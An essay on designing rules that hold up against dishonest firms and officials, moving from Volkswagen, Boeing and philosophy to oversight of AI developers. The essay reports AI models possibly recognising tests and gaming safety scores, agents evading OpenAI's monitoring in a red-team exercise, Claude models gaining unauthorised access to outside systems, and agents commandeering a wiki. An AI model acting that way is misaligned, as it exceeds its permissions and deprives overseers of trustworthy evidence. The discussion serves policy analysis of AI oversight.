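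Outsiders found the problem by testing cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments. The council had expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, from another manufacturer, stayed mostly within the limit.

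Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions for the high emissions, and recalled the cars to update their software. In its 2017 guilty plea, the company admitted that employees had used a software update to make the cars better at recognising a test, while telling regulators it was meant to fix the emissions. California's regulator tested the cars again after the recall and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception only after US regulators refused to approve the next year's diesel models without an explanation.

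More frequent testing would not have helped as long as the cars could detect every test. An honest EPA engineer who repeated the laboratory test would have got the same false result as Volkswagen. The university's engineers succeeded because they measured the cars in ordinary use and did not need the company's permission to obtain them. But their small team could not make Volkswagen explain the difference. Regulators forced it to do so by threatening to withhold approval.

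Afterwards, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under ordinary driving conditions, and the European Union introduced road tests for new models. Unpredictable tests are harder to cheat than a published laboratory test, but they allow favouritism that the published test prevents, since a captured official could choose an easy route for one carmaker and a steep one for another. A law could reduce both problems by fixing the emissions limit and the range of driving conditions in advance, then requiring a public lottery to choose the car, route and date.

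### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but it lets authorised employees of the manufacturer do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing selected these employees and paid their salaries. The practical case for this arrangement is that the FAA has too few engineers to check everything and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's Inspector General.

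The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but many of its staff had an outdated understanding of what it did. Boeing had first described it as operating only at high speed in rare manoeuvres. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the plane's tail surface about four times as far. The Inspector General found that FAA flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not.

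People at Boeing deliberately withheld some of the missing information. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed. The group's report left out MCAS, and so did the manuals and training for American pilots. A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee also describes a simulator test, which Boeing did not disclose to the FAA, in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic.

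The employees who were supposed to represent the FAA did not reliably correct this. According to the House committee, one of them agreed in 2013 to a plan to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported feeling undue pressure. They worked beside the colleagues they were checking and depended on the same employer for their careers.

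Better information was not always enough either. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots about the fault but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. A law passed in 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and gives the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, but neither change ensures that the FAA will act on what it learns.

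### Who chooses, who pays and who can repeat the test

| Check | Who chose the checker? | Who paid? | Could the firm recognise the test? | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Gujarat audits | The plant | The plant | Yes, from the agreed date | Yes, with access to the plant |
| Reformed Gujarat audits | A lottery | A central fund | Audits yes, back-checks no | Yes, and engineering colleges did |
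| Volkswagen's laboratory tests | Mostly Volkswagen, which ran them itself | Mostly Volkswagen | Yes, through software | Yes, but only a road test exposed the cheating |
| Delegated checks on the 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | Yes, Boeing ran many of them | Rarely, without Boeing's data and simulators |

Preventing firms from choosing who checks them has the best experimental support of any change, but it is hard to copy where few people are competent to do the checking. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, whereas almost nobody outside Boeing and the FAA could have assessed MCAS. A randomly chosen engineer might have missed problems that Boeing's own staff could see. The FAA could have paid Boeing's specialists from public funds and taken over decisions about their careers, though the specialists would still have depended on colleagues for information. Audits of AI companies face a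 similar shortage of independent experts.

Duflo and colleagues believe that the conflict of interest exists in every market for third-party audits, because in all the ones they know of, the audited firm hires the auditor directly. They don't expect the same remedy to work everywhere. For instance, a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's accounts, so reassigning auditors by lottery every year could be wasteful, and longer assignments might work better. Large audit firms may also have more to lose from a bad reputation, although American experience suggests this doesn't keep them honest without supervision.

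Pollution is also unusually easy to check. A dirty factory pollutes on most days, so a second sample a week or two later will usually reveal a false report. Back-checks on randomly chosen flights would probably have found nothing wrong with the 737 MAX, because MCAS became dangerous only when a sensor failed. An independent checker would have had to simulate that failure, and would have needed Boeing's design documents to know to try it.

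## May a designer ignore the character of future officials?

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly once a lottery assigned them to plants and a central fund paid them. A designer might conclude from this that officials' characters don't matter if the rules are good, but "ignoring" an institution's subjective features, such as its staff's motives and beliefs, can mean three different things.

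- A designer *refuses to rely* on good character by writing a rule that gives acceptable results even if officials lack it.
- A designer *assumes the worst* by writing the rule as if every official were a knave.
- A designer *treats character as morally unimportant* by holding that it makes no difference why officials act, provided they do the right thing.

A bank that requires two employees to open its vault together doesn't rely on the honesty of either one alone. It still assumes that they won't both be thieves, because two thieves could open the vault and share the money. The bank also cares about honesty, and would dismiss an employee who tried to steal and failed.

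### An argument for leaving character out

The case for ignoring character can take the form of an argument with three premises.

1. A designer should judge a rule by its results over its whole life.
2. The designer can neither know nor fix the motives and beliefs of the officials who will apply the rule over that time.
3. A designer should give no weight to what the designer can neither know nor fix.

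If all three are true, officials' motives and beliefs should carry no weight in the design.

Judging a rule over its whole life is sensible, since a law can outlive everyone who voted for it, but today's officials may apply the rule for much of that life. Suppose they will serve for four more years. If the legislature has a 2% chance of replacing the rule each year, the rule will last 50 years on average, and today's officials will apply it for about 8% of that time. At 10%, the rule will last 10 years on average, and they will apply it for about a third of that time. The designer of a temporary rule for an existing agency can therefore reasonably consider who runs the agency.

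Designers cannot fully know or fix the motives of future officials, but rules about recruitment, training and promotion can make honesty more or less common. In Zambia, the wording of a job advertisement changed who applied to be a health worker. Pettit (2024) argues in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that judges and the heads of statistics offices should be appointed, because elections would give them a reason to please their supporters. Even crude tests of character can reveal something. Schmidtz (2019), in *An Anatomy of Corruption*, recalls a radio interview with someone who developed tests for job applicants. About 20% of applicants said they would steal $20,000 from their employer if they were sure of not being caught. The developer guessed that they thought everyone would steal, and that admitting it would make them look honest.

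A designer can also partly shape professional culture. A law can require new inspectors to train under experienced ones and can protect those who report mistakes. But the designer's influence fades, because later officials will do the hiring and training, and they may care about different things.

The third premise is the weakest. A farmer can neither know nor control next year's rainfall, but would be foolish to ignore it when choosing a crop. The uncertainty is a reason to consider a range of possible rainfall. In the example of the risky machine, the four cases differ only in people's motives, so a designer who ignored motives would have no way to compare the three rules.

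A rule's wording can ignore motives even when the reason for having the rule depends on them. Schmidtz gives the example of a rule against nepotism, which forbids an official from appointing a brother even if the brother is the best candidate. The rule applies whatever the official's motive, although the motive determines whether the appointment is corrupt. Yet legislatures pass such rules because they believe that many officials favour their relatives.

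The argument does support a more modest conclusion, that a rule shouldn't depend on any single guess about officials' motives. This is a reason not to rely on good character, but it isn't a reason to assume the worst, because "every official is a knave" is also a guess about motives. Schmidtz asks how much power the worst ruler in living memory should ideally hold, and points out that such people do gain power. A designer should therefore plan for terrible rulers, but the argument doesn't show that they are the only case that matters. It also doesn't show that people's motives are morally unimportant just because we don't know them.

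### Depending on an official's goodwill

Designers have moral reasons not to rely on officials' goodwill, even when officials have plenty of it. The ancient Romans regarded a slave as unfree even if the master was kind and allowed the slave to do almost anything. Pettit builds on this idea with *freedom as non-domination*, which people have when nobody holds an unchecked power to interfere in their choices. He compares a dominated person to someone who faces several open doors and a doorkeeper who can close any of them at will. The person can go through any door, but only because the doorkeeper allows it.

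Suppose an inspector can cancel a shop's licence without giving a reason. The inspector is fair and has never abused this power, but a shopkeeper who wants to criticise the licensing office in the local newspaper still has a reason to keep quiet. That reason would disappear if the law let the inspector cancel licences only for listed violations and gave shopkeepers a right of appeal. This would be an improvement even if the inspector's decisions stayed exactly the same, so a designer who counted only the results of decisions would overlook it.

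In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) applies a "tough-luck test" to the state's power over citizens. If the government builds a prison near someone's home, that person should have good reason to think this was bad luck, rather than the work of officials who were hostile or indifferent to them. A decision can pass even if hostility played some part, provided the system would have produced the same decision without it. If an inspector enjoys closing an old enemy's shop over a blocked fire exit, the closure passes as long as any other shop with a blocked exit would have been closed too, but fails if other shops would have received a warning instead.

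The test favours rules that produce the same outcome whatever officials' motives are, but it doesn't imply that motives are unimportant. People want protection from hostile officials partly because it is legitimate to resent hostility from someone in power.

Almost anyone might interfere with anyone else in some imaginable situation, which is a difficulty for the ideal of freedom as non-domination. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* discusses an objection by critics such as the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argue that the theory becomes absurd when it counts constraints people barely feel as losses of freedom. But Pettit does not demand complete protection. People need enough security in their basic liberties, such as speaking and moving house, to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Social norms can sometimes provide that security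 without a law. A designer can therefore accept the ideal without treating every official as a knave.

Pettit's paper is a reply to Niko Kolodny, who thinks the more serious wrong is *subordination*, standing below another person in a social hierarchy. Kolodny argues that officials can hold power without being anyone's superior if they meet certain conditions, such as using it only for impersonal reasons, obeying their own decisions and answering to citizens. Pettit points out that these conditions could be constitutional constraints or moral ideals for officials. If they are ideals, good officials could end subordination by restraining themselves, and their character would matter a great deal. But restraint alone would not end domination, because officials who chose to restrain themselves could also choose to stop.

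### Permissions for people who mean well

If a law gave honest officials more freedom than dishonest ones, someone would have to decide who was honest, and that person would gain the unchecked power the law was trying to avoid. A fair legal system also treats like cases alike, so two inspectors with the same job and the same record should have the same powers.

William Paley's 1785 argument against permitting well-meant assassinations, which Levy reprints, also applies to such powers. Paley was a utilitarian, who judged actions by how much happiness they produced, and he admitted that some killings could do good, as could bribing one's way into parliament to serve the public. But he insisted that "you cannot permit one action and forbid another, without shewing a difference". Anyone can profess a good motive, so permitting well-meaning assassins would leave people's lives at the mercy of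 their neighbours' "spleen, fury, and fanaticism".

Levy treats the extent to which other people would misuse such a permission as an empirical question. Suppose a law lets inspectors enter homes without a warrant when they believe lives are in danger. If each well-meaning inspector does 1 unit of good and each malicious one does 20 units of harm, the law does more good than harm only if fewer than 1 inspector in 21 is malicious. A designer should consider everyone who would use a permission, but it may be worth granting even if some of them would misuse it.

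Paley's demand for a difference also suggests a remedy, which is to choose one that other people can check. If the law allowed inspectors to enter a building only when smoke was coming from it, neighbours could confirm the smoke. A malicious inspector would have far fewer opportunities to abuse the power, and an honest one could still put out a fire.

### Does distrust wrong honest officials?

Rules written for knaves don't necessarily insult honest officials, because a precaution isn't necessarily an accusation, as the contract with the trusted builder shows. A factory that searches every worker's bag at the gate accuses nobody, but if it searches only one worker's bag without evidence, it accuses that worker. The experiments on control suggest that people resent impersonal rules less. But people's reactions don't settle whether a rule wrongs them, since they can resent a fair rule or fail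 to notice an unfair one.

Honest people have a stronger complaint about the burdens such rules place on them. A rule against nepotism can deny a job to an official's well-qualified brother who has done nothing wrong. A fixed speed limit can force an honest regulator to refuse an exception that would have been safe. Their complaint is fair if a rule that burdened them less would have protected the public just as well. If no such alternative exists, the designer can at least explain the rule's purpose and apply it to everyone in the same position.

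### Duties to act for the right reasons

Some offices carry duties that an official can't fulfil merely by behaving correctly. A *fiduciary* is someone with discretionary power over another person's affairs, such as a trustee or a child's guardian. Leib and Galoob (2016), in *Fiduciary Political Theory*, argue that fiduciaries must think about their decisions in particular ways, act for the right reasons and seek out new information about the interests of the people they serve. A guardian who chooses a child's school by tossing a coin has failed in these duties even if the child ends up at the better school.

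Leib and Galoob think these standards suit judges. They leave open whether the standards suit government agencies, because lawyers disagree about how far administrative law requires officials to justify what they do. They doubt that the standards suit international law, which deals with how states behave rather than why.

*On corrupt institutions* (Mitchell, 2024) describes a judge who takes a bribe to acquit a defendant and barely looks at the evidence, which happens to support an acquittal. The verdict is correct, and the corruption lies entirely in the judge's motive. In an example from Schmidtz, a prison guard even does good by taking bribes to let innocent political prisoners escape. If these examples are right, motives matter morally even when they don't make the results worse.

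A designer can require judges to publish their reasons, disclose their financial interests and withdraw from cases in which they have a stake. These rules protect the public, but they can't make a judge care about the evidence, and a corrupt judge may still write a convincing opinion. The designer can also limit officials' discretion, so that fewer decisions depend on their motives and they have fewer opportunities to betray the public's trust.

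The designer's own motives matter too. Mitchell calls an institution corrupt when improper private gain explains its rules, as when a committee on parliamentary pay has procedures designed to let members award themselves exorbitant salaries. Such an institution would be corrupt even if its officials followed the rules exactly.

### Planning for vice does not make the result just

In *Precis of Utopophobia*, a summary of a book on political ideals, Estlund (2020) argues that people's unwillingness to do what justice requires doesn't make it any less required. In his example, Bill dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to bring himself to take it to the kerb. Bill could easily do it, so his selfishness is no excuse. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, so justice would require just as much even if all people were selfish.

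Estlund calls a requirement *concessive* if it takes someone's expected wrongdoing as given. Suppose justice requires a society to build certain institutions and comply with their rules, but people won't comply. Then it may be better not to build the institutions. But this concessive requirement exists only because people are violating the original one.

In the risky machine example, the fixed speed limit may be the right law to pass if the manufacturer and the regulator are both bad. The public then gets 30 units of value instead of the 100 it could have had from honest people with more discretion. Estlund's argument implies that the public can still complain about the missing 70, even though the designer did nothing wrong. The argument also gives later legislatures a reason to review the limit if officials become more trustworthy. They might overlook that reason if they thought justice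 simply required the limit.

It can be hard to say who is at fault when each party has adapted to the other's failure. Estlund imagines a patient who needs one doctor, Slice, to operate and another, Patch, to stitch the wound. Each will play golf whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't operate if nobody will stitch the wound, and Patch has nothing to stitch if nobody operates. The patient dies and seems to have been wronged, but neither doctor was required to act alone. A legislature and an agency can reach a similar position if the legislature withholds power because the agency has no experts, and the agency hires no experts because it has no power.

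Estlund proposes that morality can require a *combination* of actions without requiring any one person to bring it about. He admits that a requirement that applies to nobody in particular is puzzling. But such a requirement would explain why the public can have a complaint even when the legislature and the agency each have a good answer to it.

### The claims of later generations

An official who disagrees with the designer's aims counts as non-benevolent, even if most citizens have come to share the official's view. Suppose a law from 1950 bans any medical device that has ever killed a patient. By 2000, both the regulator and most citizens would accept a small risk for better treatment. A rule that prevents the regulator from relaxing the ban would then keep those citizens from getting the treatment they want.

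Pettit argues that the people must be able to amend the framework they live under, provided that no group can use an amendment to gain power over the rest. He suggests giving extra protection to basic liberties and to the public's means of controlling the government, perhaps by requiring more than a simple majority in a referendum. But if an amendment needs two-thirds of the vote, just over a third of voters can keep a rule that everyone else rejects, whether that rule protects their rights or only preserves an earlier generation's opinions.

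Pettit also distinguishes laws that everyone must obey from laws that settle who makes decisions and how. This suggests that a designer has a better case for entrenching free elections and independent courts than for entrenching a speed limit, because elections and courts help later citizens govern by their own values. The distinction isn't perfectly neutral, since designers use their own values to decide which liberties are basic.

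A designer could make ordinary safety laws expire after twenty years unless the legislature renews them. This would give later citizens a regular chance to reconsider each law, but it would also let the industry end a law by persuading the legislature to do nothing. It might be safer to require a public review and a recorded vote, and to keep the old law in force until the legislature replaces it.

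### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have long disputed whether people should plan around their own future wrongdoing. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) is one of the main works in this dispute, and the standard example is Professor Procrastinate. In the version in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung, 2019), the professor is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. The best outcome is for the professor to accept and write the review. But after accepting, the professor would keep putting it off and nobody would review the book, which is the worst outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether the professor should accept.

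*Actualists* say no, because they judge an action by what would actually happen if the person did it, including what the person would freely do later. *Possibilists* say yes, because they judge an action by whether it is part of the best course the person *could* take, and the professor could accept and then write the review.

Actualism seems to let people off too easily, since the professor escapes a duty by being lazy. Possibilism, however, can require an action that would lead to disaster. *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) describes the usual possibilist reply, which is that the professor has an unconditional duty to accept and write the review, but also a conditional duty to decline if they aren't going to write it.

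Actualists hold that the professor ought to decline, because declining would turn out better than accepting. They also hold that the professor ought to accept and write the review, because that would be better still, but nobody can do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's answer that if the professor did accept and write the review, it would no longer be true that accepting leads to no review, so the duty to decline would disappear. The professor can therefore do everything he or she ought to do.

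A designer seems to face the same choice. Giving the regulator discretion over the risky machine leads to the best result if later officials and firms do their duty, and the worst if they don't. The speed limit leads to a tolerable result either way. A designer who reasoned like a possibilist might choose discretion, because discretion combined with good conduct gives the best result. A designer who reasoned like an actualist would consider how officials and firms would in fact behave under each rule, and would choose the speed limit if they were going to behave badly.

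But the professor controls both the acceptance and the review, whereas the designer controls only the rule. Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, imagines an assistant who decides whether to accept on the professor's behalf. The professor still ought to accept and write the review, but the assistant knows the professor won't write it and so ought to decline. Enoch argues that other people's expected wrongdoing is part of the circumstances in which we act. If a child is drowning and the lifeguard won't jump in, a bystander who can swim should do so, whether or not the lifeguard has a good excuse.

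Possibilists can agree, because they ask people to take the best course open to them, and a designer can't act as an honest regulator forty years from now. According to the encyclopedia, many possibilists reason similarly about advice. They accept that a friend should advise the professor to decline, even though they think the professor ought to accept. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares this to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what adults say. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell the child to turn right. So on either theory, a designer should plan for what later officials will do, even if they ought to do something better.

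The designer usually doesn't know what future officials will do. *Probabilism*, a more recent proposal, is meant for people who think the future is open, so that there may be no fact yet about what someone would freely do. A designer can instead work with the chances of good and bad conduct, though the rule may affect those chances.

Planning for wrongdoing can also make it seem acceptable. Enoch describes a university deciding whether to treat mothers and fathers differently when it grants tenure. Mothers often do an unfair share of the work at home, and a policy that ignored this would disadvantage them. But a policy that adjusted for it might help make the unfair division seem normal. Enoch thinks there is no general way to resolve this conflict.

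The designer is sometimes also one of the people who will carry out the rule. A legislature that creates a safety agency will vote on the agency's budget every year. If it decides not to create the agency because it expects to underfund it, it is in the professor's position rather than the assistant's. Legislators can treat the conduct of officials who haven't been born yet as part of the circumstances, but they can't use their own future votes as an excuse, because they could vote for the money.

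## Which AI rules survive a dishonest developer?

The companies that develop the most capable AI systems run most of their own safety tests and keep much of the evidence internal. A dishonest developer can hide a bad result, choose a lax examiner, or train a system to score well on a test without making it any safer. Considering how a rule would work against such a developer does not imply that any existing company is dishonest.

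### Auditors that the company hires

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of any kind. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised four layers of protection. It will monitor its models during training and use. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor will check the monitoring again. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

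The companies later agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

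The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company therefore chooses its own auditor, presumably pays the bill, and receives the report through its own board. Factories in Gujarat bought favourable pollution readings under a similar arrangement, even though their auditors had to report to a regulator. A company that ignores the accord breaks no law. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

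The accord could still help an honest but careless company, whose directors might otherwise never hear about a problem. It does little about a dishonest one, which can hire a lenient auditor and keep the report to itself.

Some companies have accepted stricter terms than the accord asks for. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible choices, but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

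Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI could still keep a fact secret by refusing to confirm it, but Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI refused.

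A company can also loosen a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its promise to slow or stop development unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility and listed costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as delaying the general release of a powerful model for months. Those steps are some evidence of good faith, but a rule that must still work when the developer is dishonest can't let the developer decide when to loosen it.

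### What reviewers learned from unpublished evidence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is funded by donations and accepts no payment from developers, though they give it access to their models and free use of them. It therefore has no fee to lose by reporting bad news, but it still needs the companies to continue its access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says this access is at the companies' discretion and far from the independence that bank examiners have.

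In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because the safeguards were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

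Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk was low, but the unpublished material affected how long that view would hold. When a model is safe because it can't do much harm, a more capable successor may not be safe.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they would probably have missed a lie in it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR made only minor wording changes and clarifications, which did not alter its conclusions. The same contract would have let a dishonest developer suppress the review.

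A second review, published in November, used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had publicly reported that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though it also described a speed-up of more than two as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

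A figure of 1.97 is both "less than two" and "about two", so Anthropic's wording could be accurate and still lead readers to imagine a lower number. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

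Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Those reasons for redacting may be good, but a dishonest developer would give them too. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them, so readers could at least see where they were relying on trust.

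In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

### Grading audits by how much deception they could catch

Readers of an AI audit can't easily tell whether it was light or thorough. In 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and several colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, an auditor spends a limited time on a system and relies heavily on what the company provides. Higher levels require more access and more independent checking. The highest is meant to give confidence even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Rival states would need roughly that level of assurance to trust each other's compliance with a treaty.

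On such a scale, METR's October review would probably rank near the bottom and its November review somewhat higher. With grades, a developer couldn't present a week of document reading as a full investigation, but it could still choose to undergo only that week of reading. A law would therefore have to set the minimum level, and someone other than the developer would have to assign the auditor.

Even an honest auditor needs something worth measuring. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, thinks the science doesn't yet support the auditing that people are discussing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and that there is no settled method for testing whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment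 tests, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor could confirm such a score and still know little about how the model will behave.

Anthropic has warned that safety tests can be easy to manipulate and that their results can change with details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but an AI model may learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it, so even the developer may not know that the results are misleading.

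One answer is to examine what happens in ordinary use. In October 2026, METR reported on a three-week attempt by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, which it has since begun to do. A developer can't easily train a model to pass this kind of examination, because the examiners choose their attacks as they go, but this one required OpenAI's permission.

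### Reporting accidents and near misses

Incidents in real use can reveal what tests missed, if someone reports them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The White House's AI task force has told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, but the accord does not legally require them to.

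California's narrow definition of an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, plus some cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test, so a break-in that injures nobody would probably not count. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. If reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lost business, and a hidden incident had a one in ten chance of coming to light, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to make reporting cheaper than hiding it.

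A developer also can't report what it doesn't know. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 records, and disclosed those cases in July. In August, while assembling files for METR, it noticed that the search had missed a set of records, which contained the fourth case. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

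Preparing material for an outsider exposed something that Anthropic's own search had missed. But Anthropic chose to look and to publish the result. A reporting duty that covers only known incidents gives a dishonest developer a reason not to search. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public.

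A stronger rule would require developers to keep complete records of what their agents do and to let an outside body search a random sample. Developers could still delete records, but a gap in a log is easier to prove than a failure to mention something.

### Employees who know what happened

Employees can reveal evidence that no auditor would think to request. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. They disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, but that the company objected to the way it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared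 that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

In the same week, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that the leading companies weren't nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz quotes the statement in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson thought the remedy had to go deeper than particular laws and change the companies' culture.

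Outsiders can't yet tell which account of the dismissals is right. A developer can cite confidentiality to silence a researcher, and a researcher who has leaked real trade secrets can claim it was for safety. A law can avoid judging motives by listing in advance whom employees may talk to. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the power to act, but it doesn't list private evaluators such as METR. If private evaluators do the work of inspectors, their contracts should probably let employees speak to them freely, and the law should protect employees who do.

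Whistleblowers are still a last resort. They need to understand what they have seen and be willing to risk their careers, and a dishonest developer can divide up the work so that few people see enough to be alarmed.

### Private regulators that compete for clients

Few officials know enough to examine an advanced AI system, and governments can rarely match the salaries that developers pay. In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, proposed *regulatory markets*. The government sets target results, such as a maximum rate for a type of accident, and licenses private regulators who can show that they achieve them. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods.

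Regulators might compete by being lenient. If two regulators charge the same fee, but one finds 80% of a system's faults and the other 20%, a dishonest developer will hire the second, and an honest developer in a hurry may too. Hadfield and Clark expect the government to prevent this by checking the regulators' results and withdrawing the licences of those that fall short.

How the government pays regulators also matters. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han warn against paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Better detection makes developers more careful, so a regulator that invests in it has less to catch and so earns less. Bova and colleagues would pay regulators by default, and withhold the money when the government discovers that a regulator missed something it should have caught. This removes the reward for ignoring unsafe behaviour,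 but only if the government can discover what the regulator missed.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed an opt-in version in 2025. A developer certified by a licensed private body would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers do with its models. If the government withdrew the body's licence, every developer that body had certified would lose the protection.

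This gives developers a reason to avoid a lenient body. Suppose the protection is worth $200 million a year to a developer, and a lenient body would save it $10 million a year in safety costs. If the lenient body has a 10% chance of losing its licence each year, the developer expects to lose $20 million by choosing it and is better off with a strict one. If the chance is only 3%, the expected loss is $6 million, and the developer is better off with the lenient body. The remedy therefore depends on a government willing to strip several powerful companies of their protection at once, which would become harder as more of them joined the same body.

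Certification is also voluntary, so it does nothing about a developer that expects to fail and doesn't apply. Victims can still sue that developer, but the threat of a lawsuit deters it only if they can trace the harm to the company and the company can pay the damages.

### A test that unsafe developers choose not to take

All of these rules need someone to catch the developer. A regulator could instead try to write rules under which developers with unsafe systems choose to stay out of the market. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann et al., 2026) shows when this is possible if the regulator can see only how a system behaves on a limited number of tests.

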